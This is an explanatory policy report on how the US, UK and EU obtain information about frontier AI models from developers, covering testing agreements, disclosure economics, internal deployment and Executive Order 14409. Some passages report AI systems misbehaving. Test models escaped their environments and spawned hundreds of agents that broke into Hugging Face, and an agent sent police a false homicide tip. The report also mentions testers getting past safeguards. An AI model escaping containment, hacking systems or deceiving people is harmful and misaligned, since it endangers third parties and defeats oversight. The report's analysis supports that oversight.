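# How governments learn about AI systems from industry and contractors

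## Who is involved: developers, contractors, institutes and regulators

A government testing institute may want to know whether a company's unreleased AI model could help someone break into a bank's network. To find out, it has to ask the company for the model, a second version without the safeguards that make the model refuse such requests, and the results of the company's own tests. In the United States and the United Kingdom, the institute depends on the company agreeing to each of these.

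The companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) have most of the information about them, including what went into their training, what they did in tests, and how staff and customers use them. Governments need this information for tasks such as protecting their own networks, writing rules, buying software and deciding whether to intervene. They get it through several channels, which differ mainly in who can start the exchange and whether the company may refuse.

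The test in the example is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For a cyberattack, the testers might give the model a practice network with known weaknesses and record how far it gets. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Testing with the safeguards on gives some idea of what an ordinary user could get out of the model, while testing with them off comes closer to showing what the model is capable of. The second kind of test matters because somebody may find a way round the safeguards or steal the model. Only the developer can supply an unreleased model without its safeguards. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the US federal standards agency, developers "frequently" give the agency's testing centre models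 with reduced or removed safeguards. The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

An evaluation's findings also depend on what the testers record. Many models now work as agents, carrying out a task in many steps without a person prompting each one. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Testers who check only the final booking may record a success and miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

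### What each party can see and compel

A developer trains an AI model and usually also runs it for customers. It can see more than anyone else, from the training data to the logs of daily use, but it doesn't see everything. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon in November 2026 that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A developer has no legal power over a government, but it controls the model, so where cooperation is voluntary it largely decides which version testers get, for how long, and how much of its own data to share with them.

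An institute is a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks but cannot order a developer to do anything. It sees what the developer shares and what any customer could see. Open-weight models are a large exception, because anyone can download their trained parameters and an institute can test them without permission. The US centre assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026.

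Contractors are outside organisations that work for a government under a contract or research agreement. Some build and run tests. Others sell the government AI systems, so a developer that sells a chatbot to a ministry is also a contractor. A testing contractor sees only as much of a model as the developer and the contract allow, and cannot compel the developer to show it more. The argument for using outside organisations is that governments lack the necessary capabilities in-house. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that no federal institution combines the flexibility, scale and technical depth that the work needs, and proposes a new federally funded research centre to supplement what the Commerce Department already has.

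A regulator is a government body with legal power to demand information, set conditions or impose penalties. Its power to demand information is limited in practice because it has to know what to ask for.

An auditor checks from outside whether a developer does what a rule, a standard or its own policy says. When the developer is the client, it controls what the auditor sees. The Associated Press notes that the large AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. Company leaders signed voluntary commitments at the White House in September 2026 that cover independent external audits, internal evaluations and oversight by company boards, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports. The government may not see the resulting audits, because the auditor answers to the client unless a law or an agreement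 provides for government access.

### Institutes and regulators in practice

The US institute is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is part of NIST in the Commerce Department. Its tasks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, leading tests for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The list includes no power to make developers hand anything over. A June 2026 executive order was meant to give the government more visibility into models before release, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, but CAISSI's arrangements with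 developers remain voluntary.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is in the same position. "AISI is not a regulator", MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get access to models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anything will happen when a company and the public testers disagree about whether a model is safe.

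UK AISI had no legal remedy when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it the model, or in the weeks that followed. It could only ask for access, and ministers could lobby on its behalf. Anthropic released the model to approved partners on 1 September 2026, and this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to MPs that no organisation outside the US had the model, and that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. It was then reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models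 from UK agency*. In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A government can have powers over AI developers that its institute lacks. Business Standard reports that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, a step well outside CAISSI's remit. An institute's advice can also influence policy. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that the British prime minister committed himself to seeking major safeguards after a letter from UK AISI, though a cyberattack on the Department for Work and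 Pensions had also made the issue more pressing for him.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, regulates general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It began demanding information within the month, and in early November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. According to ECO, Virkkunen explained that the companies do report incidents, as the law requires, but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Office can get the information it needs only if it knows what to ask and the company knows the answer.

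Britain has not settled whether the same body should test AI models and enforce the rules on them. The MPs want a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result. One plausible reason for the separation is that a developer may be more willing to give an unsafeguarded model to a body that cannot punish it. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, de Zoete credits "trusted relationships" for his institute's access. But September showed that a developer's trust is little help when someone else tells the developer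 to wait.

On 19 October the British government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), who criticises the amendment in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and require tests of their models. A month after the amendment was tabled, the MPs' report still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's framework.

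### From the 2023 commitments to CAISSI

The US and British arrangements have been voluntary from the start. In 2023, under President Joe Biden, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments on the "safe, secure, and transparent development" of their models. According to the Associated Press, these included sharing details with a new division of the Commerce Department and following the administration's guidelines for tests and transparency reports. The new division was the US AI Safety Institute. Alongside it, NIST set up a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* dates the consortium to 2024. The UK founded its own AI Safety Institute in 2023.

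Both institutes dropped the word "safety" in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February and kept its initials. In June the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its purpose. The Commerce Department complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that the new centre would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", as quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. CAISI continued testing for national security risks and kept the agreements with developers, renegotiating them to fit its new instructions.

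The second renaming followed an executive order of late September 2026, which directed federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. By early November, CAISI had become CAISSI. The new name can mislead because researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, while CAISSI tests the models that companies are building today. According to TechRadar, the order for now applies the term to the same technologies that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence.

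CAISI works from a weak position. The administration hired and dismissed one director within days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The Associated Press (AP) reported in November that CAISI, which receives $10 million a year and had stopped publishing its research, still had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the AP that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political pressure on its findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

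### The stages of a model's life

A government would want to learn different things about a model as it moves from the laboratory to its users. During training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers using very large quantities of data until the model performs well. At this stage, the government would ask about the data, the model's emerging abilities, and whether the test environment can contain it. The AI Office has asked more than 30 companies for summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. ECO describes a containment failure in which two models that OpenAI was still testing generated more than 700 agents that joined in breaking into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models.

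The company often deploys the model internally next, for use by its own staff, sometimes long before the public hears of it. From then on the model is part of a deployed system, which means a model in use together with its surrounding software. The software affects the risk, so a model running as an agent with passwords and access to the company's servers poses different risks from the same model in a chat window. A government might ask which systems the model can reach, who monitors it and what has gone wrong so far. Outsiders can see almost nothing of this stage unless the company lets them, and the British MPs list weak controls on internal deployment among their ten gaps.

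The useful facts before release are the evaluation results, the evidence that the safeguards hold, and who will get access. Developers told the MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the evidence reports that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. A mistake is more serious with an open-weight model, because the developer cannot reliably recall it once people have copied it.

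Testers evaluate one version of a model, but the developer can later retrain it, change a filter or connect it to new tools. These updates are easy to overlook. Developers also replace models quickly. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1. The government then has to ask what has changed and whether the old evaluation results still apply.

Once customers use a model, knowledge about it is spread across several parties. The developer may see the requests, but the customer sees the consequences, sometimes after a third party does. The Associated Press mentions a recent case in which an AI agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Who should report such events is partly a matter of law. Before the British amendment appeared, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, warned in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises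 greater safeguards* that a reporting duty might fall only on the operators of essential services, the "victims", and leave out the AI companies.

### The channels

| Channel | Who starts it | Voluntary for the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | An institute asks, or a developer offers | Yes, in the US and the UK |
| Contracted tests | A government body hires a contractor | Usually; the contract binds the contractor, and access to unreleased models still needs the developer's consent |
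| Standards work | A standards body invites companies to take part | Yes |
| Reporting laws and formal requests | Lawmakers set the duty; a regulator sends the requests | No |
| Monitoring and incident reports | The developer, a customer, a victim or a journalist | No where a law requires reports, as in the EU; otherwise yes |
| Government purchasing | A government agency, as the buyer | Yes until the developer signs; the contract binds it afterwards |
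| Audits | Usually the developer, which hires the auditor | Mostly, unless a law or contract requires one |

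## Why developers know more about their systems than governments do

All of these channels exist because a developer can learn things about its model that an outsider cannot. Economists call this information asymmetry, where one party knows things relevant to the other's decisions that the other does not. Governments have mostly started with disclosure as a remedy, but it addresses only part of the problem, and a company that can choose what to disclose has good reasons to leave out what a government would most want to know.

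### What developers hold

A developer's records begin with training: the datasets, the methods for cleaning them, the amount of computing power and the behaviour that the training rewarded. A government with access to these records could anticipate a model's abilities before anyone tests them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests, for example, that developers give governments a list of all the biology data they train on, including experimental protocols.

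The developer also has the results of its own tests, some of them on versions of the model that nobody outside the company will ever use. Developers publish a wide range of test results, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies often leave out the detail outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

Once customers start using a model, the developer can see from its logs what people ask for, how often the safeguards block requests and which accounts it has banned. An agency planning defences against AI-assisted fraud could learn a lot from these logs. The developer may also be the first to hear of an incident, and the only one to know of a near miss, in which a system almost caused harm.

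Outsiders know least about a company's internal deployments and its plans, which include the next training runs, the abilities it expects from them and the likely release dates. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) argues for sharing some of this before a training run starts, because it would help others prepare and make risks easier to assess.

Governments know some things that developers don't. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that no private company can match the government's expertise in defending against hostile states. A developer may therefore have a worrying test result but be unable to judge how serious it is. Kolt and colleagues expect that national security officials who received such a result could propose further tests.

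### What disclosure can and cannot fix

Disclosure works when the developer has the information the government needs. Suppose a company's testers find that a model gives real help with growing a dangerous pathogen, and the company keeps the result to itself. The government can learn the result by obtaining the test report.

It works much less well for conduct. A government may want to know how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous abilities, or whether anyone reads the monitoring system's alerts. The company can describe its procedures in full without showing that its staff follow them. Economists call this hidden action, and the remedies are inspections, logs that staff cannot secretly edit, protection for employees who report problems, and penalties large enough to make care worthwhile. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that the opacity of AI development makes it difficult or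 impossible for outsiders to assess companies' safety claims.

Some facts about AI systems are still unknown to everyone, including the developers. A model may have an ability that no test has revealed, or a flaw that appears only when thousands of copies work together. Virkkunen has remarked that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Governments can't obtain such facts through a legal demand until somebody has done the research.

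Companies have some control over which facts remain unknown, since they decide what to investigate. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, a paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Ezell and Bucknall describe four ways firms can obstruct evidence about risk. A firm can influence what research is done and how, control who sees the results inside and outside the company, affect how far other people trust the evidence, and avoid acknowledging a risk at all. They draw these categories from the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries. They argue that AI firms may have similar incentives, which does not establish that AI firms have done the same things.

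It can be hard to tell from the public record whether a developer is withholding a fact or doesn't know it. For example, if a model's training data included the questions from a test, its score on that test exaggerates its ability. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on whether they measure this overlap and publish the result, and found that none did so adequately. A reader cannot tell from this whether a company measured the overlap but didn't publish the result, or never measured it.

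### A model of voluntary disclosure

That doubt is enough to undermine the best argument for leaving disclosure to companies. Suppose each developer's system has a level of risk, *r*, between 0 (harmless) and 1 (the worst case), with every value equally likely. The government wants to know *r*. The developer wants the government to believe *r* is low, and can prove the true value at no cost if it has run the tests.

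If every developer has the evidence and the government knows this, all of them end up disclosing. Suppose they all start out silent. The government assumes the average risk, 0.5, so every developer with a risk below 0.5 gains by proving it. The remaining developers have risks between 0.5 and 1, so the government now assumes 0.75, and those below 0.75 gain by disclosing too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the riskiest developer has nothing to gain. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this result in 1981.

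Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained why managers might withhold information even when releasing it would not affect future earnings. In his model, investors are unsure whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with none. The same reasoning applies to AI developers.

Let *q* be the probability that a developer has evidence of its risk. The government knows *q* but cannot tell which developers have the evidence. A developer with evidence discloses if its risk is below some threshold *t* and otherwise stays silent. The silent developers are then a mixture:

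- Developers without evidence make up a share 1 − *q* of all developers, and their average risk is 1/2.
- Developers hiding bad results make up a share *q*(1 − *t*), and their average risk is (1 + *t*)/2.

The government's belief about a silent developer is the weighted average of these:

[(1 − *q*)/2 + *q*(1 − *t*)(1 + *t*)/2] ÷ [(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *t*)]

A developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so this belief has to equal *t*. Setting the two equal and simplifying gives *qt*² − 2*t* + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

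*t* = (1 − √(1 − *q*)) / *q*

| Probability that a developer has evidence (*q*) | How the government judges silence (*t*) | Share of informed developers that stay silent | Their true average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.586 | 41% | 0.793 |
| 0.9 | 0.760 | 24% | 0.880 |
| 0.99 | 0.909 | 9% | 0.955 |

When half of developers have evidence, 41% of those that have it stay silent. The government judges every silent developer at 0.586, which is too low for those withholding evidence, whose true average is 0.793, and unfairly high for those with no evidence, whose average is 0.5. As *q*, the share of developers with evidence, approaches 1, the threshold above which they stay silent also approaches 1, and everyone discloses, as in the 1981 result.

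The numbers illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates for the AI industry. They depend on several assumptions, some of which fit AI badly. One is that a developer can stay silent but cannot lie. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith's Stanford lecture notes on this family of models, assumes that disclosure is truthful, for instance because an auditor certifies it. AI developers often have no such check, and a company could publish a favourable test and omit three unfavourable ones.

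Another assumption is that developers lose nothing by disclosing. If proving its risk causes a developer a loss equivalent to 0.1 on the risk scale, perhaps because the evidence reveals a trade secret, the riskiest 20% stay silent even when every developer has evidence and the government knows they all do. A further assumption is that whether a developer has evidence is unrelated to its risk. If companies avoid testing where they expect bad results, developers without evidence are riskier than average.

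The last assumption, that developers care what the government believes, matters most for the institutes. Developers in the model presumably care because the government can act on its beliefs, just as investors who distrust a silent company can sell its shares. CAISI and UK AISI have no comparable power, so a developer may lose little by leaving them suspicious. A regulator that can restrict an AI model is more like the investors in Dye's model.

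Even so, the model suggests that a law could help by requiring every developer to run certain tests and letting the government confirm that they took place. This would push *q* towards 1 without forcing anyone to publish a result. Developers could no longer plausibly claim that they hadn't looked, so the government could treat silence as close to an admission. This works only if the government knows about the duty and believes that companies obey it. If every developer tests but officials still think there is only an even chance that any one of them has, they will assign a silent developer a risk of 0.586, and the riskiest 41% will still hide their results.

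Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A duty to test could counter this. Ezell and Bucknall include mandatory experimentation among their seven groups of policy options, alongside measures such as outside risk assessments and whistleblower protection.

Developers have promised to tell governments about dangerous models, but the promises leave a lot to the company's judgement. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) records some of these promises as of July 2025. Anthropic committed to notifying a US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than the company's ASL-2 level. Google DeepMind wrote that it "aims to share information" with appropriate authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material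 risk. In both cases the company runs the tests and decides whether the result meets the condition. A government that hears nothing cannot tell whether the company decided the condition was not met or decided it was met and did not report it.

### What companies tell the public

The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers the most systematic evidence on voluntary disclosure. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 34 indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. One indicator is whether the company discloses the size of its training data.

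Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public sources. For those six, they used an AI agent to find material they had missed and checked what it found. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond with corrections or new disclosures, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

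The 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies scored worst on the resources used to build their models, averaging 9.2 points out of 34. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each scored 3 or less in that category. Companies also shared little information about how people use the models and with what economic effects.

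The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the researchers had since made the test harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they made several indicators stricter so that companies would get credit only for useful information. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 stayed the same, so the 17-point drop is a poor measure of how much more secretive companies became. Other evidence does suggest that they became somewhat less open. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated this edition of the index as the latest, although the flagship models the index covers were well out of date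 by then.

Companies have remained unwilling to answer questions. Four of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 safety ranking (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) did not respond to its survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

The three most transparent companies in the Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. This fits the disclosure model reasonably well, since a business customer can switch suppliers if one won't answer its questions. But thirteen companies are too few to establish that explanation, and Wan and colleagues note that scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into its report.

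The Index measures public disclosure, so a developer that gives an institute its full test results in confidence may still score badly. The Index is a better guide to what most governments can see, because most have no testing agreement with any developer.

### Models that stay inside the company

Releasing a model publicly creates evidence that the company does not control. Users complain, researchers probe the model, journalists write about it and competitors look for weaknesses. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that internal deployment produces none of this evidence, so governments know only what companies choose to tell them about it. The paper contrasts this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing begins.

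Outside signals about models still in testing are rare, but they do exist. For example, people outside OpenAI noticed when models it was still testing broke into Hugging Face. But a government that learns about a model this way learns too late to prevent the break-in.

Internal models can also be riskier than public ones built on the same technology. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research. An internal model may be able to read the company's private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. An employee with the right permissions can change its instructions, and could make it do something harmful by accident or on purpose.

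Companies have commercial reasons to keep their best models to themselves for longer. AI Frontiers suggests that a company has little reason to sell competitors a tool that speeds up its own research. Its example is an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at a leading mathematics competition in 2025, months before any planned release. The incentive grows as models become more useful to researchers, so the gap between what companies have and what the public can see may widen.

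Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules, the California and New York laws, and a proposed federal law as they stood in January 2026. They found three gaps in how these cover internal deployment:

- **Unclear scope.** It is often uncertain when research becomes deployment. The two state laws refer to models that a company uses "extensively" inside its own business, but neither defines the word.
- **Fixed checks on changing systems.** A company might assess a model in January and then retrain it, give it new tools and connect it to other systems throughout February. If the company judges each change to be minor, it may never have to report the combined effect when it happens.
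- **Missing information.** A regulator cannot request documents about a system it has never heard of. The proposed federal law would let officials demand code, training data and the model itself, but they would first have to know whom to ask.

The third gap is circular because regulators need information to establish their right to demand information. New York's law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to register, but registration doesn't identify the systems they run internally.

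These findings come from a close reading of legal texts. Kwon and Casper did not measure how many risky systems companies use internally, and the nature of the problem made that impossible. They acknowledge that closing the gaps has drawbacks. A broad definition of deployment could burden ordinary research, while a narrow one would be easy to evade. Regulators could base the duty on what a system does, such as performing work the company relies on or accessing sensitive infrastructure, but they would have trouble checking the company's description. A threshold based on computing power would be easier to verify, though it might miss dangerous systems and catch harmless ones.

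### What developers should report, and to whom

Developers can disclose information without publishing it. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers give different information to different recipients, depending on what each could do with it.

Only governments would receive commercially sensitive material about development and deployment. This would include current and upcoming training runs, model designs, computing power, data, and present and expected uses. For cybersecurity, it would also include data centre locations and known weaknesses in the software the developer relies on.

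Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive safety test results, evidence of dangerous abilities, reports of incidents and near misses, and descriptions of what the developer does to prevent harm. If someone used a model to write malware for a crime, for example, they would all receive a report that described the misuse without revealing how the developer built the model. Developers would receive this information only if they also contributed, so that a company could not benefit from its rivals' information without sharing its own.

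The line between these categories is blurry, as Kolt and colleagues admit. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably is a safeguard, but it may also be a valuable product improvement. A developer that wanted to keep it from competitors could call it a product improvement.

Kolt developed the proposal at Google DeepMind, where two of his co-authors worked, so it gives weight to developers' concerns. It is untested, and its success would depend on the receiving government body having secure systems, technical skill, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. Kolt and colleagues named the American and British institutes among the likely recipients. Both lack that legal authority, and CAISI's small budget and reported contacts with the White House raise doubts about its capacity and independence.

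### Reasons for withholding information

Developers have several reasons for keeping information back. Most are better arguments against telling the public than against telling a government.

**Trade secrets.** A competitor that learned a company's training methods could copy them without paying for the research. This is a strong reason not to publish the methods, but it is a reason to withhold them from a government only if they might leak or if transparency laws might force officials to release them. Kwon and Casper note that other high-risk industries have handled this with confidentiality protections that still let regulators check what companies tell them.

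Trade secrecy is an especially weak excuse for withholding information about dangers, because competitors already exchange some of it. *FMF Information Sharing* describes what members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, share with one another, including information about ways round safeguards, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) wants any mechanism for passing on such information to be precisely scoped, which would limit how much developers report but still leave room for them to report a good deal.

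**Security.** Details of how a company protects its models would help thieves, so they should not be public. Sharing them with governments also carries some risk, because each additional copy can be stolen or lost. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 a staff member at the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Developers have been careless too, and the same article describes a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023. A government can reduce the risk by limiting who receives the information, or by sending its experts to examine the most sensitive material at the company.

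**Legal exposure** can be a stronger reason not to tell a government something than not to tell the public, because a regulator can use what it learns to impose penalties. A report may also become evidence in a private lawsuit. Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which would protect companies from liability arising from what they report. It is hard to protect the act of reporting without excusing the underlying harm, and a company that could escape responsibility for a harm by reporting it would have less reason to be careful.

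Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, found that when firms risk lawsuits for withholding bad news, they disclose less good news, because investors take silence as a better sign. Marinovic and Varas still conclude that a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to get information out of firms. Their model concerns companies and investors, but a government that wants to know about dangers would probably accept hearing less good news in exchange.

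A detailed account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen could be useful to the next person who tries. That is a very good reason not to publish it, but it hardly justifies withholding it from the officials responsible for biosecurity, who need the detail to judge the threat. Those officials should restrict its circulation and leave out agencies that have no use for it.

A company that admits to a near miss may look worse than a competitor that had the same problem and said nothing. Kolt and colleagues would let developers report some incidents to one another anonymously, but think a government with secure systems should receive the developers' names. Companies could also commit to reporting as a group, each paying a deposit that it gets back if it takes part in good faith. This would reduce each company's fear of being the only one to report.

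The leading developers have already largely accepted that governments should be told more than the public. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, they promised to be open about their safety measures except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They agreed that they should still share more detailed information with "trusted actors", including their home governments. For most of the companies that the UK institute wants to test, that is the US government.

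## Testing agreements between developers and government institutes

In a testing agreement, a developer and a government institute settle in advance which models the institute may examine and on what terms. By May 2026, CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) had agreements with five leading developers. Those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were new, while those with OpenAI and Anthropic were older agreements that had been renegotiated, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

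### One test from start to finish

According to NIST, the agreements let CAISI assess models before and after release and do research with the developers. In Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, described her company's agreement as joint work to test its frontier models, assess their safeguards and reduce risks to national security and public safety. Microsoft also announced a similar agreement with UK AISI. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website detailing the three new American agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

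Once an agreement is in place, the institute needs access to a particular model, and what it can learn depends on the form of access. Testers using the ordinary interface send requests and read answers as a customer would. They can see how the product behaves, but if the model refuses to write a program for breaking into a computer, they can't easily tell whether it is able to. If testers can also run the same tasks on a version with reduced or removed safeguards, the difference in results is a rough measure of how much protection the safeguards add.

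Internal documents, such as the developer's own test results or a description of how its filters work, give testers information they could not get by questioning the model. They can save time by showing where the weak points probably are. But testers have to trust that the documents are accurate unless they can repeat the developer's work.

The testers then choose tasks, decide what counts as success and run the model on each task many times, since a model can fail at a task once and complete it on the next attempt. CAISI's agreements allow it to test in classified environments. This probably lets testers build tasks from information the government keeps secret, such as the methods of a foreign intelligence service, without showing it to the company.

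CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government who work on AI and national security and regularly give feedback on its evaluations. The taskforce gives CAISI, a small centre, some access to expertise it doesn't have on staff, such as in biological weapons. Other departments can also learn about a model this way before its release, though it is unclear from NIST's announcement how much of a result each department receives.

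After testing, the institute reports its findings to the developer. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims of the agreements, so the developer decides how to respond to any problem. If testers find a way of wording requests that gets past a model's refusal to help with pathogens, the developer could retrain the model, add a filter, or release it unchanged and accept the risk. CAISI can advise against releasing the model unchanged but cannot prevent it.

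The public may learn about the test from the developer's system card, which companies publish with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and test results. People could also read CAISI's own assessment reports until June 2026, when the administration stopped the centre from publishing them, according to Transformer. CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations does not show how many found a problem or how many of the problems the developers fixed.

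### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 President Trump created a second route for the government to see unreleased models, and put different officials in charge of it. He had called off the signing of an earlier order because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, whose third section covers unreleased models. The order also deals with the defence of government networks and a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The text is on the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* page.

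Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to set up a system for reviewing models. They were the Treasury; the Department of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The departments had to consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through NIST.

Their first task was to develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is not on this second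 list.

The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but exceptionally helpful for making a biological weapon would fall below it, although CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may have to ask whether its model is covered without knowing what the threshold is.

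The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that government officials still make the final decision. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. An extra check would take time, which is a drawback when the whole review may last no more than a month.

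The departments' second task was to design a voluntary framework together with developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

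Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March 2027, it could give the model to the government as early as 30 January. The public might get the model weeks after the banks did. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that allowed only two days would still comply with the order.

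Anthropic had already announced in April 2026 that it would give selected organisations early access to its Mythos model so that they could improve their defences before the technology became widely available, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The order gives the government a say in which organisations get early access but contains no criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish some.

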